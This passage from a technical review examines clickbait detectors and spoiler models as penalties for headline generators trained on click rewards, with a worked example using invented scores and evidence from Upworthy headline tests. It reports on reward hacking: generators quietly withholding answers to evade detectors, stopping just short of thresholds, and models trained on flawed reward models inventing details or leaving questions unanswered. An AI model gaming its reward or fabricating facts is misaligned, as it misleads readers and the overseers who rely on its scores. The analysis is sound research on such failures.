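The competition scored only spoilers copied from the article. The organisers left freely worded ones to later work because judging them reliably would have needed much more human labelling. According to Michaluk and colleagues, the dataset also contains freely worded human spoilers, but the official scores compare every entry with the copied text. The winning models could have worded their answers differently, but the scoring favoured copying.

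This is a problem for a penalty because a useful spoiler often has to reword the article. The best answer to a headline may combine two sentences or turn an anecdote into a plain statement. A spoiler model that rewords the article well would score lower on this test than one that copies a sentence containing the answer along with a lot of other material.

### Larger language models

*Generating clickbait spoilers with an ensemble of large language models* (Woźny and Lango, 2024) describes a system that generates all three types of spoiler using language models with 13 billion parameters. Vicuna first turns the post into a question. Three fine-tuned versions of Vicuna and LLaMA each write an answer, another model predicts each answer's BLEU score, and the system keeps the answer with the highest predicted score. In the best version, an extractive DeBERTa model replaces two of the three language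 models for phrase and passage spoilers.

That version had a BLEU of 65.3 on phrases, 30.3 on passages and 28.6 on multipart spoilers, or 44.5 overall. A plain extractive DeBERTa reached 56.0, 20.1 and 2.1. Part of the gain came from the rewriting, since DeBERTa's overall score rose from 32.2 to 37.8 when it was trained on questions instead of the original posts. Woźny and Lango didn't compare their system with the SemEval entries, one of which, John King, had already scored higher, with 48 overall and 44 on multipart spoilers. The comparison is only rough because the extractive baselines in the two papers differ.

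Two of the paper's examples show why combining models helps. The post "Agency might plant a garden on the moon" leaves out the agency's name. DeBERTa returned "NASA", while Vicuna returned "lunar sunlight". For "10 habits of incredibly happy people", Vicuna listed the habits and DeBERTa failed. The ranking model selected the correct answer both times. However, it was trained to predict BLEU, so it favours answers that resemble a reference and has all the weaknesses of that standard.

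*Mitigating Clickbait* (Pal, Das and Srihari, 2024) reports far higher BLEU-4 scores, 90 on passage spoilers and 82 on multipart spoilers, for LongT5, a model that can process long articles. The passages average 24 words, so a score of 90 means reproducing the annotator's choice almost word for word. The best SemEval entry had reached 36. The appendix describes shortening each article to the five paragraphs most similar to "the generated spoiler" but doesn't explain where that spoiler came from. If it was the annotator's spoiler, the model received a large hint. The appendix also describes the model as untrained on the task, whereas the main text describes it as fine-tuned. These figures are too far out of line with other results to rely on unless someone else reproduces them.

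The 2025 IberLEF task tested freely worded spoilers. Its organisers wrote 500 spoilers for Spanish tweets, and systems had to write theirs in at most 280 characters. Only three teams entered, and Díaz Cerecetto and Paiva had the highest BLEU score, 0.436. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the task's examples and included three worked examples in the prompt. Each showed how to identify what the tweet withholds, turn it into a question, find the answer in the article and summarise it without repeating the tweet. Gemini wrote six spoilers for each tweet, and a second copy of Gemini chose among them.

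Choosing among six attempts raised BLEU from 0.389 to 0.436. The two researchers looked at the spoilers and found that the first attempt often missed key facts and that a good one might appear only on the third, fourth or sixth. They also found that the model needs the whole article. When they gave an earlier model, Gemma 3, only a few extracted sentences, it often replied that there was no answer, because the answer was in the text they had left out.

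Human judges preferred a different system from the one whose output overlapped most with the reference spoilers. *Overview of IberLEF 2025* (González-Barba, Chiruzzo and Jiménez-Zafra, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4, prompted with a few examples, did best in the manual evaluation, where its spoilers scored 3.88 out of 5 for accuracy and completeness. With only three teams, this is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect from the blood-sugar example. Much stronger models have appeared since, and they could probably score well above 3.88.

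### ClickGuard and its informativeness measures

Michaluk and colleagues have also turned their detector into a browser extension, *ClickGuard* (different from the detector of the same name whose punctuation counts were mentioned earlier). It puts a coloured risk badge next to each link on search and news pages. When the user opens an article, it shows a clickbait score, an explanation and a spoiler.

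The explanation relies on the group's informativeness measures, of which there are 25 in the full list. They cover length, capitals, punctuation, pronouns, sentiment, variety of vocabulary and ease of reading. Several of them go into a combined score:

baitness = (eye-catching + curiosity + sentiment + ease of reading) / 4

The curiosity part is the formula from the last section, which gives headline C the same score as the summary A. The eye-catching part is

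eye-catching = (bait punctuation + 3 × share of capital letters + count of numbers) / 3, with a maximum of 1

Headline A scores worst here, at about 0.35, because it contains a number, the 20 in "20-minute". Headline B scores about 0.12 because of its capitals, and C scores about 0.02. The number in A is part of the information missing from B and C, so a generator penalized for using numbers would have a reason to leave out this kind of detail.

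Only one of the 25 measures compares the headline with the article. It averages the embeddings of the words in each and calculates how similar the two averages are. All three headlines are about blood sugar and would probably score as similar to the article, because averaging a text's embeddings captures its topic but not whether it contains a particular fact.

A separate component generates the spoilers. The group tried extracting them with RoBERTa and fine-tuning T5-large, but had trouble with incoherent output and limited computing power, and settled on GPT-4o-mini. Neither of their papers reports a score for the spoilers. The extension's spoiler summarizes the whole article in one or two sentences, which may save a reader time but would make a poor penalty. A summary nearly always contains something the headline leaves out, so even headline A would seem to withhold information.

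### Using a spoiler as a penalty

Researchers built these tools for readers, so a tool can show no spoiler when its confidence is low. Hagen and colleagues recommend this, and Fröbe and colleagues suggest that the first products should spoil only posts for which a phrase is enough. A penalty, however, has to assign a number to every headline the generator writes, including headlines that withhold nothing.

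The corpus contains no examples of those, since all 5,000 of its posts are clickbait and have a spoiler. A later version of SQuAD includes unanswerable questions, but Hagen and colleagues chose the older one because they did not expect any clickbait to be "unspoilable". That was sensible for their purpose, but given headline A, their model would still return its best-scoring stretch of text. If that is "a 20-minute walk", it only repeats the headline, and a penalty that counts added information would stay low. If it is the number of people in the study, an honest summary would look as though it withheld something. Three of the SemEval teams started from models trained on the later version of SQuAD, but then fine-tuned them on posts that always had an answer.

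The Spanish task allows the reply "no answer", but with a different meaning. One of its tweets asks whether coronavirus vaccination will be compulsory, and the article doesn't answer the question. "No answer" is therefore the correct spoiler, and the tweet deserves a heavy penalty. For headline A, the same reply would mean that the headline left no question open, so a penalty would have to distinguish between the two cases.

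Hagen et al. and Fröbe et al. both avoid the problem by assuming that a perfect detector has already picked out the clickbait. In practice, an imperfect detector would have to do this. If it missed headline C, the spoiler model would never receive it, so the penalty would also miss headlines that calmly withhold information. A better solution is to train the spoiler model on complete headlines too, with an empty spoiler as the right answer. The 2017 corpus has thousands of tweets that raters did not find baiting, but a tweet with a low rating may still be incomplete, so someone would have to check each one against its article.

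The most common errors differ by spoiler type and would distort a penalty in different ways. Phrase spoilers are the most reliable. When they fail, the model tends to return a wrong name or thing, like the lunar sunlight, which adds information to the headline just as the right answer would. A penalty based only on the amount of added information might therefore be about right by accident. Copying models most often choose the wrong text for passage spoilers, and the scores are least informative there, because several sentences may answer the question equally well.

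For multipart posts, a model that copies a single stretch of text returns at most one item of the list, and language models can also leave items out. The spoiler is then too short, which makes the headline seem to withhold less than it does. For "10 habits of incredibly happy people", a spoiler with one habit would contain only a tenth of what the reader has to click for. Such a penalty would be too small for list headlines, which are among the most familiar forms of clickbait.

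## What a penalty does to an optimised generator, in theory

When the reward is clicks minus a clickbait penalty, a short formula gives the mix of headlines that a fully trained generator would write. We can use it to work out which headlines gain from a penalty before training anything.

### The penalised objective and its optimum

For a given article, let y stand for any headline the generator might write. Its click score is r(y), its clickbait score is c(y), and the penalty weight is λ, so its net reward is r(y) − λc(y). Training also charges the generator for straying from the reference model. The full objective is

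average of [r(y) − λc(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(y) is the probability that the generator writes headline y, and π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference model writes it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the headlines the generator writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. β is the price of each unit of divergence. The best possible generator is

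π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp((r(y) − λc(y))/β) / Z

where exp is the exponential function and Z is the sum of the numerators over all headlines, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each headline starts with its probability under the reference model. Training multiplies that by a factor that grows with the headline's net reward, and a small β makes the factor more extreme.

To prove this, call the distribution in the formula π*. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) − λc(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the maximum is at π = π*. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives the result in much the same way and traces its history. Physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann distribution, control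 theorists were using it by 2007, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. DPO is built on the same formula.

### The three headlines under a penalty

The example below applies the formula to the blood-sugar headlines, using invented scores. The click scores are 0 for the summary A, 2 for the loud headline B and 1.5 for the sober headline C. Under the reward model's formula from the first section, B would beat A in 88 percent of tests, and C would beat A in 82 percent. The reference model writes all three equally often, β is 1, and the table uses a penalty weight of 3.

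| Headline | r | c | r − 3c | exp(r − 3c) | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (summary) | 0 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.741 | 27.1% |
| B (loud, withholds) | 2 | 0.95 | −0.85 | 0.427 | 15.6% |
| C (sober, withholds) | 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 1.568 | 57.3% |

The next table compares this outcome with the reference model, with training on clicks alone, and with a threshold penalty that subtracts a flat 3 from any headline with a clickbait score above 0.5.

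| Training | A | B | C | Mean clickbait score | Headlines that withhold the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.47 | 67% |
| Clicks only (λ = 0) | 7.8% | 57.4% | 34.8% | 0.68 | 92% |
| Proportional penalty (λ = 3) | 27.1% | 15.6% | 57.3% | 0.38 | 73% |
| Flat penalty of 3 above 0.5 | 17.1% | 6.3% | 76.6% | 0.34 | 83% |

The proportional penalty lowers the mean clickbait score from 0.68 to 0.38, but the share of headlines that withhold the answer falls only from 92 to 73 percent. Most of the drop in score comes from replacing B with C. The penalised generator scores lower than the model before click training (0.38 against 0.47) but withholds the answer more often (73 percent against 67), so a publisher who watched only the score would wrongly conclude that it produced less clickbait. The flat penalty gives the lowest mean score of the four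 but leaves more withholding than the proportional one, because C is under the threshold and is not penalised.

This happens even though the detector is accurate. Its scores of 0.10, 0.95 and 0.35 are close to the invented human ratings in the section on detectors, which averaged 0.00, 0.93 and 0.33. Its mean squared error on these three headlines is about 0.004, far below that of any real detector on the Webis test set. The problem arises because the raters themselves found C only slightly baiting.

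### Why the generator settles on the sober headline

The move from B to A can be split into two edits. Toning B down to C lowers the click score by 0.5 and the clickbait score by 0.60, so it raises the net reward once λ exceeds 0.5/0.60, or about 0.8. Naming the walk, which turns C into A, lowers the click score by another 1.5 and the clickbait score by only 0.25, so it raises the net reward only once λ exceeds 1.5/0.25, or 6. Between these two values of λ, C has the highest net reward.

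A heavy enough penalty therefore works in this example, but only because the detector scores C somewhat higher than A. If it scored both at 0.10, as the detector in the earlier example did, the penalty would be the same for both, and C would remain about 4.5 times as common as A at any λ. C's share would approach 82 percent as λ grew.

The result also depends on the reference model. One trained on good newspapers might write A 80 percent of the time, B 5 percent and C 15 percent. Click training would then raise withholding from 20 to 57 percent, and a penalty weight of 3 would reduce it to 30 percent, much lower than with equal starting shares. Even so, penalised training would roughly double the odds of C against A, as it does from any starting point when β is 1 and λ is 3. Optimising harder increases the share of C further. With equal starting shares and λ still at 3, halving β to 0.5 raises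 C from 57 to 77 percent.

A generator can therefore evade a detector without intending to, as long as the detector gives low scores to headlines that quietly withhold information. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a similar conclusion with a model from economics, in which an employee divides limited effort among several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. They show that an AI system optimised this way puts too little effort into the qualities its evaluator doesn't measure, provided that it behaves as if it maximised some objective, even if it doesn't literally have one. This result follows almost directly from their assumptions, since the model gives unmeasured qualities less relative weight from the start. It also understates the problem for headlines, because the system in their model only neglects unmeasured qualities,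 whereas a click reward favours leaving the answer out.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows how specific the effect can be. The study trained generators of one to two billion parameters on two reward models, neither of which could check facts. One gave higher scores to confident details than to honest uncertainty. Generators trained on it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97 to 100 percent of test questions, up from 83 and 95 percent before training. The other gave higher scores to displays of diligence. Generators trained on it invented far less (17 and 30 percent) but left 67 and 98 percent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up instead. Those responses are quite close to headline C, a responsible-sounding text without the answer. Agreement with a user's wrong suggestion, which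 neither reward model scored higher or lower, hardly changed.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies how the true value of a model's outputs changes as optimisation pushes the model harder toward a proxy, an imperfect measure of that value. According to its theorem, the average true value changes direction at most once, so it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Which of these happens depends on whether the proxy agrees with true value among the lowest-scoring outputs and among the highest-scoring ones. The penalised reward in the example is such a proxy, ranking B lowest, A in the middle and C highest. If A serves readers best, the proxy correctly ranks A above B but wrongly ranks C above A. Average true value can then rise before it falls, because mild training mostly removes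 B and harder training puts more and more weight on C. The theorem as stated covers any bounded true value, which is too broad, because a true value with two separate peaks along the proxy's ranking can give an average with two peaks. The result holds when true value changes direction at most once along the ranking, as it must with only three headlines. In practice, a publisher who can measure true value on a sample of headlines can look for the turning point and stop training there.

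### Building a penalty from a spoiler

A more direct remedy is to measure the missing answer itself. A spoiler penalty could do so in three steps:

1. A spoiler generator reads the headline and the article, works out which question the headline raises and extracts the answer. If the headline leaves no question open, it returns an empty spoiler.
2. A second model, standing in for a reader, sees the headline and the question but not the article, and tries to answer.
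3. The spoiler score s(y) is the share of the spoiler that this reader model fails to recover. It is 0 if the headline gives the whole answer and 1 if it gives none of it.

The generator's reward becomes r(y) − λc(y) − μs(y), where μ is the weight of the spoiler penalty.

Existing work supplies parts of this. *NoticIA* (2024), a dataset of Spanish clickbait articles, includes a prompt for finding a phrase in the article that answers what the headline hints at, in as few words as possible. That prompt would serve for the first step. For the other steps, Spinoso-Di Piano and Cheung offer a template in *Does This Summary Answer My Question?* (2024). They had the language model Llama 3 answer a question from the full text, then calculated the probability it gave to the same answer when it could read only a summary. One minus that probability would be a graded spoiler score. Long answers need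 an adjustment, because the probability of any exact wording shrinks with every word. A list of ten habits would be easier to score item by item, so that a headline naming two of them gets 0.8.

In the running example, s is 0 for A and 1 for both B and C. Adding μ = 3 to λ = 3 changes the shares to 88.2 percent for A, 2.5 percent for B and 9.3 percent for C, so withholding falls from 73 to 12 percent. The two penalties have different effects. With the spoiler penalty alone, the shares would be 63 percent for A, 23 percent for B and 14 percent for C. B would be more common than C because the spoiler penalty does not count B's capitals against it.

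The penalties lower the mean click score from 1.67 after click training to 1.17 with the clickbait penalty and 0.19 with both penalties. With these numbers, a generator that answers its own questions loses nearly all of the click score it gained by withholding the answers. The loss could be smaller in practice, because a real article would allow more than three headlines and some summaries attract more readers than others.

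No published system appears to train a generator with a reward built on clickbait spoilers. The closest work is on summarisation. *Reinforced Extractive Summarization with Question-Focused Rewards* (2018) describes a system that summarises an article by selecting words from it. The system is rewarded for how well a reader could answer important questions about the article from the summary alone, measured by the log-likelihood of the correct answers. Arumae and Liu (2019) continued this work in *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards* and found that the summaries compared well with those of strong existing systems, both on automatic measures and in human judgement.

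Both of these systems take their questions from a summary that a person wrote, so the questions are fixed before training starts. With a spoiler penalty, the question comes from the headline, so the generator can change it. "New findings on blood sugar" gives almost no information, but a spoiler model might find no particular question in it and return an empty spoiler. Fixing the question for each article in advance, for example "What lowers blood sugar?", would close that loophole, but someone would have to decide which fact each article's headline should include.

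### Where a spoiler penalty can fail

Every headline omits something, so the measure has to separate the fact that answers the headline's question from the article's other facts. If the spoiler model returned a minor detail for headline A, such as the number of people in the study, s would be 1 for all three headlines. A penalty that is the same for every headline cancels out of the formula, so the shares would return to 27, 16 and 57 percent, their values without the spoiler penalty.

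The spoiler model may also answer the wrong question. For headline C, it could return "blood sugar", which answers what the habit lowers. The reader model can find that in the headline, so s would be 0 and C's share would rise to 67 percent. Such mistakes only lower the average score on a fixed test set, but they do more damage in training, because the generator learns to write the kinds of headline on which the spoiler model fails.

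A capable reader model can make the spoiler score too low, which is the opposite of the problem with a weak one. A large language model given the headline "The evening habit that researchers say lowers blood sugar" might well predict a walk after dinner from its general knowledge. The score would then be low, although many human readers would still have to click to find out. One could correct for this by putting the same question to the model without the headline and counting only what the headline adds.

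The most serious problem is that a headline can reveal a false answer. A fourth headline, D, might read "A 20-minute walk after dinner cures diabetes". It names the walk, so a reader recovers the whole spoiler and s is 0. With an invented click score of 2, a clickbait score of 0.30 and the same starting probability as the others, it would make up 78 percent of the output under both penalties. A penalty on withholding can thus push a generator to exaggerate, and the detector may score the exaggeration too leniently to stop it. If the headline instead named the wrong habit, such as skipping dessert, a design that compares the reader's answer with the article's would expose the error, but a spoiler model might return nothing because the headline is a complete statement with no open question.

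The remedy is a separate check on accuracy, and commercial systems already have one. *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a headline generator at the Chinese internet company Baidu, on a platform with more than 100 million daily users. Its reward is the sum of a predicted click rate, clipped to keep extreme values from destabilising training, and three other terms: one for length, one for accuracy and safety, and one for differing from the editor's original title. A further bonus favours variety among the candidates. The accuracy term gives a headline 1 if it is consistent with the article and safe, and a penalty if it isn't. Headline D should fail this check, but headline C should pass because everything in it is true, and none of the other terms measures whether it answers the question it raises. A reward with both the accuracy check and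 a spoiler penalty would cover both faults.

### Weights, caps and thresholds

So far the penalty has mostly been additive, with a fixed weight λ. Few editors would know what λ = 3 means, so it is more natural to cap the mean clickbait score, at 0.38 for example, and derive the weight from the cap. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) works this out for a model that should be helpful while staying within a limit on harm. The best generator under a cap has the same form as before, with λ set so that the mean clickbait score equals the cap. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) had already shown that a constrained problem of this kind becomes an ordinary unconstrained one once λ is set correctly.

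Finding λ is simple because the mean cost never rises as λ rises. Chittepu and colleagues draw several outputs from the reference model for each of a small set of prompts, estimate the mean cost at a trial value of λ, and raise or lower λ until the mean cost meets the cap. The generator then writes several answers without being retrained, and a program picks the one with the highest net reward. This worked better than the other methods they tried for steering a finished model. Aperstein and colleagues apply their clickbait penalty at a similar stage, while the generator is writing the headline.

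A cap on the detector score makes the goal easier to state but doesn't change what the detector measures. In the running example, a cap of 0.38 gives a λ of about 3 and the same 73 percent rate of withholding. Tightening the cap to 0.20 raises λ to just under 8 and cuts withholding to 39 percent. But the detector's mistakes are also multiplied by nearly eight, so a generator would avoid any harmless feature that the detector wrongly scores as clickbait. A cap on the spoiler score would be closer to the real aim. Limiting withholding to 10 percent of headlines without a detector would require a μ of about 4.7.

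Any cap on an average lets good outputs offset bad ones. A generator could stay under the cap by writing plain summaries for dull articles and sensational headlines for exciting ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) reports the same effect in safety training. About a third of the outputs in each batch were still unsafe at the end of training with a limit on average harm, compared with only a few when each output was penalised for its own excess over the limit.

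That alternative is a threshold penalty, which, as the table shows, has no effect on headlines that score below the threshold. The flat version is also abrupt, since a headline scoring 0.51 loses 3 points and one scoring 0.49 loses none. Penalising only the excess, 3 × (c − 0.5), removes the jump but penalises B less, and 86 percent of the headlines still withhold the answer. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) instead applies the threshold to the average score, with a fixed-weight penalty that takes effect only when the average exceeds the limit. Below the limit the penalty has no effect on training, so a click-trained generator would again be trained on clicks alone until its average rose back above the limit.

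Generators may also learn to stop just short of a threshold. Wang and colleagues tested this by checking every output whose scores from two reward models differed by more than a set amount, and penalising it if a better reward model showed that the high score was undeserved. They then looked for a pile-up of outputs just under the threshold, as economists do with incomes just below a tax bracket. They found 3.7 percent more outputs there than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1 percent more when the checks were random. This is weak evidence at most, because the uncertainty on the difference just includes zero and the share of outputs that triggered a check rose during training, from a planned 5 percent to 8.2 percent.

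Having editors or a large spoiler model compare every training headline with its article would be expensive, but either could check a random sample. Wang and colleagues tested random checks, varying how often they checked outputs and how large the penalty was while keeping the average penalty constant. Checking 20 percent of outputs with small penalties gave better results than checking 2 percent with large ones, which was hardly better than no checks. They think that rare, large penalties made training erratic because a few outputs dominated each update. The generators were small and a stronger reward model did the checking, so the best rate for headlines could well be different.

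### Retraining the detector

If a generator finds headlines that the detector underrates, an obvious response is to label some of them and retrain the detector. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied the general version of this loop in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four rounds, they collected new outputs from the generator, obtained preference labels for them, retrained the reward model and trained the generator on it. The gap between the reward model's scores and the true ones shrank from round to round, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

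Two of their findings would also apply to a clickbait detector. Training on the labels from all rounds worked better than training on only the latest labels, so a publisher should keep the old examples of loud clickbait when adding soberly worded ones. Restarting the generator from the reference model in each round was the most reliable choice. Generators that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover, even with a better reward model.

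Their labels, however, came from a larger reward model that defined what counted as true, so every new label was right by construction. Clickbait labels record how baiting a headline looks. The detector in the earlier example gave C a score of 0.10, while the raters gave it 0.33. With that detector, λ = 3 and the other scores unchanged, 83 percent of the generator's headlines would withhold the answer. Retraining could at best raise C's score to the raters' 0.33, which would lower withholding to 74 percent. More rounds with the same instructions to raters would not lower it further. That would require raters to see the article and judge instead whether the headline leaves out the fact it makes readers want to know.

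## What readers' clicks reward, from headline experiments

The click scores in the blood-sugar example are invented. They imply that headline C, which hides the walk, would beat the plain summary A in 82 percent of headline tests, and that a generator would benefit from naming the walk only if the penalty weight exceeded 6. If withholding information attracts real readers less than these scores suggest, a lighter penalty would be enough. Most of the evidence on what readers reward with clicks comes from tests Upworthy ran on its own site.

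### The Upworthy Research Archive

*The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) published every headline test that Upworthy ran between 24 January 2013 and 30 April 2015. The 32,487 tests compared 150,817 versions, which were shown 538 million times and received 8.2 million clicks. Each version combined a headline with an image, and Upworthy's software picked one at random for each visitor. Researchers first got a sample of 4,873 tests to help them form hypotheses. They got most of the rest only after a journal had accepted their analysis plan. This arrangement, called a registered report, makes it hard to pick out flattering results afterwards.

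A single headline test provides little evidence about which wording works better. The average version was shown 3,569 times and got 54 clicks, according to *LOLA*. At that size, two headlines' click-through rates must differ by nearly 40 percent for the difference to be statistically significant. A headline that truly earns 10 percent more clicks would beat the other in only about 70 percent of tests, and most wording effects are smaller than 10 percent.

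Upworthy didn't design the tests for research. Its writers had no notion of a control group and submitted the headlines they thought would draw the most clicks, so the archive mostly compares enticing headlines with each other and rarely compares one like C directly with one like A. Editors watched the results come in and stopped a test when they were satisfied, so a headline that was ahead by chance could be recorded as the winner. The archive also includes only the opening of each article, so the full texts would have to be recovered before a spoiler generator could be run on it.

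A more serious fault is that many tests between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014 were probably not random, as Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024) reported in *Author Correction*. A web cache, which stores finished pages so that the server needn't rebuild them, seems to have sent out one version at a time. One headline might then have gone to the morning's readers and another to the afternoon's, so any difference in clicks could come from the audience rather than the headline. The fault may affect 7,004 tests, or 22 percent, and Matias and colleagues advise leaving them out of any causal analysis. Researchers who published before July 2024 generally could not have followed this advice.

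### How vague a headline can be

Experiments before the archive gave mixed results on whether withholding information in headlines works. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025), in *When curiosity gaps backfire*, list nine results from comparisons of curiosity headlines with summaries. Three favoured the summaries, two favoured the curiosity headlines and four showed no clear difference. The results may vary because most of these experiments treated curiosity headlines as a single category, although curiosity depends on the size of the information gap. In trivia experiments, people are most curious when they are about half sure of the answer, and less curious when they have no idea or almost know it.

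Aubin Le Quéré and Matias therefore scored every headline for concreteness, meaning how easily a reader can picture what it describes. They averaged published ratings of the words in each headline, in which "tomato" gets 5, "sound" 3.7 and "idea" 1.62. They counted names of people, places and organisations as 5. They left out most function words but kept pronouns and pointing words such as "this", because headline writers use them to widen the gap. The scores correlated at 0.61 with the judgments of 176 people who rated 320 of the headlines.

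Concreteness only roughly indicates how much a headline withholds. Headline C should score lower than A because a habit is harder to picture than a walk or a dinner. But an invented headline such as "A surgeon dropped a tomato, and then this happened" is quite concrete and still withholds the outcome.

The main analysis covers 35,910 headlines in 8,977 tests, with the image held constant within each test. (It probably excludes the faulty period, because it starts from 17,867 of the 22,743 tests in the main release, which is 21 percent fewer.) The statistical model lets the effect of concreteness depend on how concrete the competing headlines are:

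effect = 0.168 − 0.058 × average concreteness of the test

The effect is the change in the log-odds of a click when one headline is two standard deviations more concrete than another. It is zero at an average concreteness of about 2.9. Below that, the more concrete headline tends to get more clicks, and above it the vaguer one does.

| Average concreteness of the test | Predicted CTR, vaguer headline | Predicted CTR, more concrete headline |
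|---|---|---|
| 2.06 (the vaguest test) | 0.86% | 0.91% |
| About 4.4 (the most concrete test) | 1.17% | 1.06% |

The gain from concreteness is statistically significant only in tests with an average score below 2.58, which are 8.7 percent of the total. The loss is significant above 3.06, in 50.9 percent of tests. Upworthy's headlines were therefore too concrete to maximise clicks far more often than they were too vague. But at the average score of 3.08, the formula predicts just 1 percent or so fewer clicks for the more concrete headline, and the loss approaches 10 percent only at the very top of the scale.

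The turning point is less certain than the comparisons within each test. Random assignment makes two headlines for the same article comparable, but tests with vague headlines may have been about more abstract subjects. An editor who made all the headlines for one article vaguer might therefore not see the same reversal.

### Pronouns, questions and emotional words

In their registered report *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023) looked at specific words instead. They used 24,333 pairs of headlines from the archive, each pair with the same article and image and run in the same week. With a logistic regression, they estimated how each of eleven features changed a headline's odds of having the higher CTR. The last column below converts the coefficients into the chance of having the higher CTR when the two headlines are otherwise evenly matched.

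| Feature found in only one of the two headlines | Coefficient | Chance that this headline wins |
|---|---|---|
| "I", "me", "my" | +0.24 | 56% |
| "He", "she", "it" and their other forms | +0.22 | 55% |
| Negative-emotion words | +0.18 | 54% |
| "A" or "an" | +0.12 | 53% |
| "They", "them", "their" | +0.09 | 52% |
| Greater length | +0.07 | 52% |
| "You", "your" | +0.05 (not significant) | 51% |
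| Positive-emotion words | −0.04 (not significant) | 49% |
| "We", "us", "our" | −0.15 | 46% |

"The" and ease of reading had no significant effect either. A model using all eleven features predicted the winner in only 54.4 percent of pairs held out from training, and in 58.3 percent at best when the gap in CTR was large. The study also predates the correction, so roughly a fifth of its tests may not have been randomized.

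The result for "he" and "she" is the most relevant to withholding, but it is an imperfect measure because a pronoun can replace a withheld name or refer to someone named earlier in the headline. Banerjee and Urminsky (2025), in *The Language That Drives Engagement*, also conclude that such cues affect clicks at Upworthy, but that earlier research and industry advice do not always predict whether they raise or lower clicks.

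An early draft of that paper, Banerjee and Urminsky (2021), reports which cues raised or lowered clicks, though it covers only 3,346 tests from the first release and warns that the final results will probably differ. In the draft, forward reference, numbers, greater length, emotional intensity and concrete language raised clicks. Addressing the reader, positive emotion and cues that promise an answer or a lesson lowered them. For most features, an increase of one standard deviation changed the click-through rate by no more than 3.1 percent of its value.

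The draft's finding that concrete language helps on average seems to conflict with Aubin Le Quéré and Matias's finding that it more often hurts, but the two studies measure concreteness differently. In the draft, pronouns mostly count towards other features, while in the later study, replacing a name with "she" makes a headline less concrete. Both results could hold if readers like vivid detail in a headline that leaves out who or what it is about.

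Headlines with question marks, a familiar sign of clickbait, tend to get fewer clicks. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, excluded the faulty period and examined 2,892 pairs of headlines with clearly different click rates. Headlines with a question mark lost more often than those without one (a correlation of −0.174). An untuned model with 8 billion parameters, prompted to choose as a reader would, picked the questions more often. A publisher that used such a model's choices as the click reward would train its generator to write questions that readers avoid.

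One pair of headlines shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of a question mark. "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" had a click-through rate of 1.20 percent. The other headline, which named Batman, said he had PTSD and ended with "What gives?", had a rate of 0.27 percent. Besides including a question, the second headline gave two facts that the first left out. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) isolates 417 tests where only one of two headlines is a question, and it therefore treats the contrast as the effect of a question headline as a whole.

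The pattern is clearer for emotional words. *Negativity drives online news consumption* estimates that each negative word in an average headline of about 15 words raises CTR by 2.3 percent, and finds that positive words reduce clicks. This fits the regression by Gligorić and colleagues, whose list of frequent negative words includes "shocking", "horrible" and "worst". Both studies used the same archive, so neither independently confirms the other.

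### Where clicks and a penalty conflict

A penalty costs nothing in clicks when readers already avoid what it penalises. The table sorts the main cues on the Upworthy evidence.

| Cue | Effect on clicks | Click reward and clickbait penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme vagueness | Fewer | Agree |
| Question marks | Fewer | Agree |
| "You" and "your" | None, or fewer | No conflict |
| Moderate vagueness, in place of very concrete wording | More | Conflict |
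| "He" or "she" in place of a name | More | Conflict |
| Negative words such as "shocking" | More | Conflict |
| Numbers | More | Conflict if the detector treats numbers as clickbait |

Jung and An cite a 2026 study by Peters and colleagues in which numerals in headlines raised Upworthy's click-through rate by 5.2 percent. A publisher whose detector treats numerals as clickbait would therefore get fewer clicks and less informative headlines.

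The cues that a generator can drop without losing clicks, such as question marks and "you", are also among the easiest for a detector to spot. The evidence therefore fits the invented example, in which a penalised generator first moves from B to C. Dropping "shocking" would lose it some clicks, but a detector can at least recognise the word. These results don't suggest that moving from C to A would lose as few clicks.

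The regression coefficients can give a rough idea of how large the penalty weight λ must be for that second step to increase the total reward, since they are in the same units as the click score r, the log-odds of winning a test. The detector in the running example scores C 0.25 higher than A. If hiding the walk adds as much to r as a third-person pronoun does, 0.22, then naming the walk would increase the total reward once λ exceeds 0.22/0.25, or about 0.9. If hiding it instead raises CTR by 10 percent, roughly the largest effect in the concreteness study, C would win about 70 percent of average-sized tests. That implies a gap of 0.85 in r and a λ of 3.4. Both values of λ are well below the 6 that the invented scores required, though they still assume a detector that scores C above A.

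Small effects in the tests can still lead to large changes in the generator. A negative word raises CTR by only a few percent, yet, as noted earlier, standard training on headline tests made "shocking" dozens of times more common. A generator can apply the same click-raising cue to every article, whereas people write each headline separately.

### Beyond Upworthy

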